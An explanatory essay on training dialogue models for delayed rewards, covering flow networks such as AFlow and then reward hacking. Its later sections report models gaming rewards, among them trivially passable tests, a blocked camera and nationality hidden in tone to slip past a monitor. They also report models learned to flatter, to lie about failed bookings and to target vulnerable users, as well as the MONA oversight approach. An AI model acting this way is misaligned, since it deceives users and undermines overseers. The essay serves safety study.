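### Flow, reward and probability

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare the method to water running through pipes. In a dialogue, each history is a junction, each reply is a pipe leading out of it, and each finished conversation is an outlet. The flow $F$ at an outlet $x$ must equal its reward, which has to be positive. At every junction, the flow in must equal the flow out:

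$$F(x) = R(x), \qquad F(s) = \sum_{s'} F(s').$$

The sum covers the histories $s'$ that can come directly after $s$. The policy chooses each with probability $F(s')/F(s)$. Multiplying these probabilities along a conversation cancels the flows in between and leaves $R(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is the flow at the start, which equals the sum of all the rewards.

In the login example, suppose each opening leads to one outlet whose reward is that opening's success rate. The total flow is $0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5$, so the model opens with the question $0.9/1.5 = 60\%$ of the time and gets $0.6\times0.9 + 0.4\times0.6 = 78\%$ of customers logged in. If both openings were equally successful, the model would use each half the time instead of arbitrarily discarding one.

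The drawback is that the model still sends the worse opening 40% of the time, so it succeeds less often than the 90% it would reach by always asking. Developers can reduce this loss by raising the rewards to a power greater than one.

| Power | Model asks the question | Customers logged in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 78% |
| 2 | 69% | 81% |
| 5 | 88% | 87% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% |

Raising the power by one multiplies the odds of asking by 1.5, as a round of filtering does. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) report that powers of 3 to 10 are common. They also found that, even after long training, networks can still choose low-reward results more often than the theory prescribes.

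### The trajectory-balance loss

Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible conversation. Whitammer and colleagues therefore turn the condition into a loss that needs only one sampled conversation $\tau$ at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TB}}(\tau) = \left(\log\frac{Z_\theta\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{R(\tau)\prod_t P_B(s_t\mid s_{t+1})}\right)^2.$$

Here $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of the total reward. The backward policy $P_B$ gives the probability that each state was reached from a particular predecessor. A conversation history has only one predecessor, so $P_B$ is 1 and drops out. If the loss is zero for every possible conversation, the model samples conversations in proportion to their reward.

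With $Z_\theta = 1.5$, a model that asks 20% of the time has a loss of 1.21 on the question and 0.48 on the instructions. Both losses are zero when it asks 60% of the time and gives instructions 40% of the time. The loss doesn't divide credit among the replies in a conversation, because its gradient pushes them all up or down by the same factor.

The total $Z$ differs between opening messages, so a dialogue model would need a second network to predict it. *GFlowRL* (2026), which applies flow training to large language models, instead estimates $Z$ from rollouts because training the two networks together was unstable.

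Whitammer and colleagues note that when every state has one predecessor, flow training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) extends the link to cases where paths merge. The best policy for a conversation therefore has the same form as the one behind DPO, with the logarithm of the reward as the score and a reference model that treats all options equally. This means that flow training changes the loss used for dialogue more than it changes the goal.

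If the options were all possible texts and were treated equally, the many nonsense replies with tiny rewards could together outweigh the sensible ones. *GFlowRL* avoids this by keeping a reference model in its target. Another solution is to choose from a short list of strategies.

### AFlow's search for supportive strategies

*Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. At each turn, its system, AFlow, chooses one of eight strategies, such as clarification, emotional validation or collaborative planning, and then writes a reply that follows that strategy.

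Training starts from 1,500 dialogues in two collections, ExTES and ESConv. One language model plays the supporter, another plays the person seeking help, and a third rates the supporter's replies for empathy, information, naturalness and choice of strategy. AFlow builds a tree of possible conversations by repeating four steps:

1. It follows a path through the tree, favouring strategies with high estimated values, strategies the current policy finds probable, and ones it has seldom tried.
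2. At the end of the path, the supporter and the seeker write a new exchange.
3. They continue for up to three more turns, and the third model rates the supporter's replies.
4. The average rating updates the value estimate $Q$ of each history and strategy on the path.

The average covers only the replies after the one being evaluated, so a clarifying question scores well when it leads to better replies. But the ratings assess what the supporter writes, not how the seeker feels, whereas the judge in MICA estimates how well each reply meets the user's needs.

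### Balance over every stretch of a conversation

AFlow defines the flow at a history as $F(s) = Q(s)\,V_\phi(s)$, where $V_\phi$ is a learned factor. The factor is necessary because $Q$ is an average of the ratings further down the tree, while flow has to be a total. The subpath-balance loss then compares every pair of points $j < k$ in a conversation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} = \sum_\tau\sum_{j<k}\left(\log\frac{F(s_k)}{F(s_j)\,\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)\cdots\pi_\theta(a_{k-1}\mid s_{k-1})}\right)^2.$$

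An eight-turn conversation contains 36 such stretches. Short ones isolate one or two decisions, and long ones connect an early strategy to a much later result. If the equation held exactly for every turn, it would also hold for every longer stretch, so the extra terms matter only while the model still has errors to correct.

A ranking term trains the same evaluation model to score strategies. If the search found strategy $a_w$ better than $a_l$ at some history, the loss is

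$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - [V_\phi(s,a_w) - V_\phi(s,a_l)]\big),$$

which is zero once the better strategy leads by the margin $\gamma$.

Zou and colleagues prove that exact balance makes the policy sample in proportion to reward, but the proof assumes that the flow at each outlet equals its reward. Their printed loss has no term that enforces this, so $V_\phi$ can adjust to fit almost any policy. Suppose the login model asks the question 20% of the time and the value at the start is 0.66. Setting $V_\phi$ to 1 at the start, 0.147 after the question and 0.88 after the instructions brings the policy loss to zero, although the model still prefers the worse opening. The ranking term may discourage such solutions because the two kinds of score come from one model, but the proof does not cover that term.

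### Results on ExTES and ESConv

The main version of AFlow uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the table, strategy F1 measures agreement with the reference strategy, BLEU-2 measures overlap with the reference wording, and the last column measures the variety of word pairs in the replies. Each cell gives the ExTES score, then the ESConv score.

| Model | Strategy F1 | BLEU-2 | Variety of word pairs |
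|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.7 / 55.2 | 15.8 / 16.2 | 21.8 / 22.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 58.9 / 59.5 | 16.5 / 17.1 | 23.8 / 24.8 |
| AFlow | 62.8 / 63.6 | 22.4 / 22.9 | 21.1 / 21.5 |

AFlow agreed with the references more often than the two general models did, but its wording was less varied than theirs. MultiAgentESC, a baseline of several cooperating models, reached a strategy F1 of 60.5 on ESConv, so AFlow's lead over specialised systems was smaller.

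None of these measures shows whether the model helped anyone. A different strategy might have comforted the seeker just as well, and a good reply may share few words with the reference. Agreement with one reference strategy is an especially odd test for a method meant to keep several good strategies available. In the login records, the same test would penalise a model for asking the question whenever the recorded agent had sent the instructions.

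Five annotators with training or experience in counselling also compared single replies. Overall, they preferred AFlow to GPT-4o in 48.5% of cases and GPT-4o to AFlow in 16.3%. Zou and colleagues describe taking one majority verdict for each of 100 dialogues, which would give whole percentages, so it is unclear what these percentages are based on. They also describe comparing complete conversations on whether the seeker's emotional state improved, but they report no results.

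Removing parts of AFlow lowered every score on ESConv:

| Version | Strategy F1 | Variety of word pairs | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AFlow | 63.6 | 21.5 | 9.25 |
| Without flow balance | 55.1 | 16.9 | 7.65 |
| Without tree search | 53.5 | 10.2 | 6.95 |
| Without supervision of intermediate turns | 47.5 | 18.5 | 7.37 |

Flow balance therefore contributes to the results, but the table doesn't show that it beats another loss used on the same tree. When Zou and colleagues compared AFlow with SFT and DPO combined with tree search, they measured only how clearly each method separated good strategies from bad ones. When deployed, AFlow also simulates possible continuations before each reply, which takes 12 extra model calls per turn. The ablations do not isolate the benefit of this lookahead.

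### Branches with more outlets

Under exact balance, the flow into a branch is the sum of the rewards at its outlets, so a branch can get more flow just by having more outlets. Suppose the login agent can send the reset instructions by email, by text message or in the chat, and each version succeeds 60% of the time. The three outlets have a total reward of 1.8, twice the question's 0.9. The model then sends instructions two-thirds of the time and succeeds in only 70% of cases overall. An ordinary Q-value averages over the three versions, so it stays at 0.6.

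*Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* (Jiralerspong, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes this happening in games. The agents sometimes passed up an immediate win for a move with more possible continuations. The researchers corrected this by dividing each final reward by the number of options the agent had at each of its turns. With this correction, each version of the instructions in the login example would count for a third as much, which restores the 60/40 split. AFlow has no such correction, and its totals would also depend on which branches the search happened to explore.

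Unpredictable users cause a related problem. *Stochastic Generative Flow Networks* (2023) reports that earlier flow methods can fail when the same action can lead to different results. If a successful login has a reward of 1 and a failed one 0.01, sampling in proportion to reward requires 100 successes for every failure. But after the question, customers log in successfully nine times for every failure, and the opening policy cannot change that ratio.

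Jiralerspong and colleagues solve this by averaging the flow over the other party's possible responses and summing only over the agent's own choices. This gives the question a flow close to 0.9, as in the simple example. AFlow instead stores each simulated seeker's response as a separate branch, so its theory sums rewards that it should average.

### Conversations that reach the same situation

Two differently worded questions can both reveal that an account is locked. AFlow treats the resulting conversations as separate states because each history contains its exact words. Jiralerspong and colleagues point out that separating states by their history in effect multiplies a result's reward by the number of paths to it. If two questions lead to the same result worth 0.9, and giving the instructions is worth 0.6, the total reward for asking is counted as 1.8, and the model asks 75% of the time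 instead of 60%. The error helps here because asking is the better strategy, but it would do harm if the worse strategy had more variants.

Flow networks were designed for problems where paths merge, such as building the same molecule in different orders. *Flow of Spans* (2026) describes their use on trees, where paths never merge, as a degraded form of the method. A dialogue system could merge histories by recording only what it has learned about the user, but credit would then become ambiguous again. If two questions led to one shared outlet worth 0.9, each could carry a flow of 0.45, or one could carry 0.8 and the other 0.1, and both divisions would satisfy every flow condition.

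Fixing the backward policy, for example by treating all predecessors as equally likely, selects one way of dividing the flow. Shen and colleagues argue that this choice affects how well the network handles states it did not see in training.

*SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains a backward policy for agents that use tools over several turns. This policy is given the result of each action, and the method measures a step's importance by how much the backward policy differs from the ordinary one. However, the agents' histories form a tree, where each history has only one predecessor, so the true backward probability is always 1. If the learned probabilities differ from 1, a policy trained to zero loss samples trajectories in proportion to their reward multiplied by those probabilities, not to the reward alone. SkillFlow outperformed its baselines in accuracy and diversity, but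 this does not establish that its step scores divide credit correctly.

### Keeping successful branches without flow

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps alternatives open with a loss closer to DPO. The method returns to a point in a successful run, has a stronger model try other actions, and labels each branch by whether it succeeds. As in DPO, the loss trains the model to prefer successful branches to failed ones. Among successful branches, each one's target probability is proportional to the reference model's probability raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

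Suppose both login openings succeed and the reference model asks 20% of the time. The target keeps the 20/80 split with $\alpha = 1$, makes the split even with $\alpha = 0$, and makes it 33/67 with the researchers' usual setting of 0.5. Extra variants of a reply can still shift the totals, but failed branches get no share of the target. If the label comes from a single attempt, a lucky guess can be labeled as a good strategy.

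The researchers tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two text-based games and WebShop. Their method combined success and variety better than the other training methods they compared. The model trained with it also recovered most often when the researchers replaced one of its actions, which is direct evidence that keeping alternatives can be useful. None of the tasks involved conversation with a person.

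### Generating varied expert conversations

Sampling weaker routes is less of a drawback when the aim is to create realistic data. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) uses a flow network to plan tutoring and emotional-support conversations as sequences of moves, such as a hint or a sign of confusion, and a language model then writes the words. The reward measures how closely a plan resembles real conversations, not how well the conversation ends.

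They compared this method with prompting a language model directly and with REINFORCE, a reward-maximising method that used the same planning network and reward. The table shows the results when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the text. Realism measures how closely generated conversations resemble real ones, and coverage measures how much of the variety in real conversations they include. A perfect match scores 1 on both.

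| Method | Tutoring realism | Tutoring coverage | Support realism | Support coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| REINFORCE | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Flow network | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The flow network covered far more of the real variety than REINFORCE in both domains, though prompting gave more realistic support conversations. This comparison tests proportional sampling more cleanly than AFlow's because the reward and network stayed the same. However, it did not include reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which in theory has the same target.

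The added variety made the generated conversations more useful for training a classifier. A classifier trained on the flow network's tutoring conversations scored 0.64 at predicting whether a real student's confusion was resolved, compared with 0.57 for prompted conversations, 0.29 for those generated with REINFORCE, and 0.79 for real ones. Asthana and colleagues have not yet used the generated conversations to train a dialogue model, and they warn that realistic support conversations are not necessarily safe or clinically appropriate.

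## What long-horizon rewards can teach by mistake

Rollouts, critics and turn-level credit all make a model better at raising a score that arrives later. Helping the user is one way to raise it. The model can also influence the user who gives the score, tamper with what the score measures, or make the conversation longer or shorter. Unlike a one-step objective, a long-horizon objective rewards a reply for these effects on later turns.

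Farquhar and colleagues describe reward hacking as earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Such hacks can be hard to spot because early steps may look harmless or make the evaluation of later steps less reliable.

### Flattery in the middle, satisfaction at the end

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to leave their job and open a café. The chatbot's first reply asks for the figures. Its second either praises the plan or warns that the rent is too high for the expected sales. Its third helps with a letter to the bank, and the user then decides whether to give the conversation a thumbs-up.

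In this invented example, 80% of users who hear praise give a thumbs-up, compared with 50% of those who hear the warning. If the model initially praises the plan 20% of the time, the value of the history is $0.2\times0.8 + 0.8\times0.5 = 0.56$. Praise has an advantage of +0.24 and the warning has one of −0.06, the same as the login question and the reset instructions. An exact REFUEL update with $\eta = 10$ would therefore raise the probability of praise from 20% to 83%, just as it did for asking.

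The training method works correctly in both cases. The fault is in the rating. Two other measures would favour the warning:

| Second reply | An independent adviser prefers it | User gives a thumbs-up at the end | User is better off a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Warning | 80% | 50% | 60% |

Replacing the adviser's judgement of one reply with the user's rating at the end of the conversation makes the model worse. Waiting a year to see whether the café survives makes it better again, but few companies can collect such outcomes, and a chatbot's reply is one of many things that affect survival. Who gives the score also matters, because users might prefer praise even if they rated the second reply immediately.

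A reward for length would distort the conversation differently. If the model received a reward of 0.1 for each message the user sent, it could ask for the figures one at a time and put off writing the letter. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) presents a method for training agents to explore a user's traits and sustain long, high-quality conversations. Long conversations may suit a companion chatbot, but someone who needs a letter to the bank would rather finish quickly.

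### Manipulation learned from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. In each round, the model held new conversations, and the researchers added up the user's feedback on its messages. They then used KTO, which learns from examples labelled good or bad, to reinforce replies from the best-rated conversations and discourage those from the worst-rated.

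| Setting | Turns | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |
| Booking a ticket | 2 | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky step | 2 | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |

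The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In a further experiment, the only therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement were those whose short profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could target them even when the profiles did not mention gullibility. Simulated users differ from people in many ways, but the same result would require only a small minority of real users to reward harmful encouragement.

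Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed standard safety data into every round. Even at 75% of the training data, the safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all.

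Ordinary tests would have missed much of this. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language. Any difference in scores disappeared when the models targeted 2% of users. A model made to write out its reasoning first almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiments provide less evidence about long horizons than about user feedback. Two of the four settings had only one turn, so the model needed no foresight to exploit them. The advice setting does reward a delayed effect, but Williams and colleagues call its feedback unrealistic. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, they saw no clear increase in harm compared with runs of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

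### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users. It started to withdraw the update on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

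A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the sycophancy.

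Before release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

This was not a controlled experiment, so it does not isolate the effect of a short horizon. The thumbs ratings were short-term, but they also came from the people the model was being trained to please. Measuring long-term satisfaction would fix the short horizon but not necessarily the reliance on users' approval, since someone can stay pleased for months with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

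### Love reactions and retention

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the company's chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users give to about 0.1% of messages. They chose this short-term signal for its link to long-term use. New users whose share of Love reactions was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People who already like the chatbot may both react more and return more, so this correlation does not show that earning more hearts brings people back.

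They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on scores for helpfulness, safety and predicted Love reactions. Each version gave the Love score a different weight and answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
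| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%, but the larger one is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's introduction describes the gain of up to 28% as compatible with maintaining helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop.

Love reactions were chosen partly because they predicted continued use, but training on them taught the model to close conversations. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one example it said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on Love reactions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

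Han and colleagues did not report whether more users came back. They suggest retention and trust as future training signals, but warn that very long-term signals are harder to predict from individual replies. Even a successful reward for retention would measure whether people return, and they could return because the chatbot helps them or because they have come to depend on it.

*Position* (2026) argues that preference labels that reward affirmation make models more sycophantic, and that optimising narrowly for short-term approval can conflict with users' long-term interests. It cites reports of users whose fears or delusions grew over conversations as a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. According to family members, the users took ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the chatbot agreed with them. These reports describe harm that builds up over many replies,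 but they do not measure how often this happens or identify which training signal causes it.

### One-step optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues propose a different way to train models for later goals. Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). At each step, the model learns to maximise

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,\big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big],$$

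where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but the prediction must not depend on what the action actually led to. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained that this still rewards good long-term plans, but only those that humans understand.

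In the café conversation, an overseer would read the exchange up to the second reply and judge whether praise or a warning was likely to help. The thumbs-up after the third reply would not affect the reward for the second, so the model would not be rewarded for putting the user in a good mood.

The paper makes this precise by defining a control incentive. A model has an incentive to control something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates this incentive for every later state and reward, whereas MONA creates it only for the current step. That step still includes the overseer's approval, so the model can gain by making a bad reply look wise. If the overseer prefers flattery, the model will learn to flatter. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step.

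The MONA paper compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both in the main experiments. Only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests so simple that bad code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer at first, which left it room to improve but made the set-up less natural.

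In the second environment, the model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

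The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for a double reward. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

These experiments show that removing credit for later rewards can prevent multi-step hacks that the overseer has not noticed. None involved a conversation with a user, and the two that used language models lasted only two steps.

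### Approval based on outcomes

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model decided on each rewritten application, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the rewriting step. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because tone affected the frozen copy's decisions.

REFUEL and CollabLLM also score a reply by simulating what follows. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the safest, overseers consider how they would finish the task and approve actions that would help. Simulating the outcome with the model's own policy comes fifth, just ahead of using the real outcome. They argue that a perfect simulator creates incentives similar to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator prevents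 some hacks by accident. For example, a model cannot learn to flatter from a simulated customer who never responds to flattery. Making simulators more realistic can therefore also make manipulation easier to learn.

Farquhar and colleagues raise the same objection to hindsight labels, which can reward an early action that makes a later result look better than it is. They expect foresight, combined with other protections against single-step hacks, to be safer for models that far exceed human abilities.

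Real overseers also have to learn what to approve. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in the grid environment with approval learned from examples. The first two rows of the table come from the original researchers' released results for a small neural network.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
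| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it also seldom did the task. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. An agent that usually fails has little chance to discover a hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The overseer also relied on knowledge that MONA is meant to work without. Its approval score was the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking, and someone had to know what hacking looked like to train the hacking prediction.

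### What each approach can miss

The main drawback of MONA is that the model learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

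The same can happen with an ordinary support question. Suppose the overseer expects the login question to lead to success only 50% of the time, and the reset instructions 60% of the time. MONA will train the model to send the instructions to everyone, and success will stay at 60%. Training on outcomes would reveal that the question leads to success 90% of the time. Records from human agents could correct the overseer's estimate, but they would not help with a strategy that no human had tried.

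The main argument for optimising outcomes directly is that real results can correct an overseer's mistakes. People often misjudge a reply before they see its effects. The shoppers, for example, rated a misleading assistant as highly as an honest one until they learned what they had bought. Outcomes such as a successful login are also relatively hard to fake. Training on them can find good plans that nobody proposed, and developers can monitor for hacks and correct the reward. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised in 2025 that the systems of the time probably did not need MONA, and that developers should try better monitoring first.

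The case for far-sighted approval is that outcomes can also mislead, and a capable model can learn to produce misleading ones. If developers penalise the behaviour a monitor detects, training on outcomes can reward the model for hiding that behaviour. With approval, the overseer does not need to recognise every hack, because early steps that are useful only for a later hack earn no extra reward. A mistaken approval also affects fewer turns. If an overseer wrongly approves a flattering reply, the model learns to give that reply, but earlier turns are not rewarded for preparing the user to welcome it. However, MONA removes only the incentive that this part of training would create for multi-step hacks, and a model could still pursue one for reasons it had acquired elsewhere.

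Developers can also combine the two. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that optimises real rewards for the current step and the next $M$ steps, then relies on approval for everything later:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r^I(s_j,a_j) + r^A(s_{t+M+1},a_{t+M+1})\right].$$

In the grid environment, a longer horizon made up for inaccurate approval but also made hacking more likely. With very noisy approval, some horizons still produced good performance without hacking.

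Dialogue training needs a sound measure whatever the value of $M$, because a horizon long enough to teach a model to ask a useful question is also long enough to teach it to flatter. With $M = 1$, the login question gets credit for the successful login one turn later, and praise for the café plan gets credit for the thumbs-up after the same delay.
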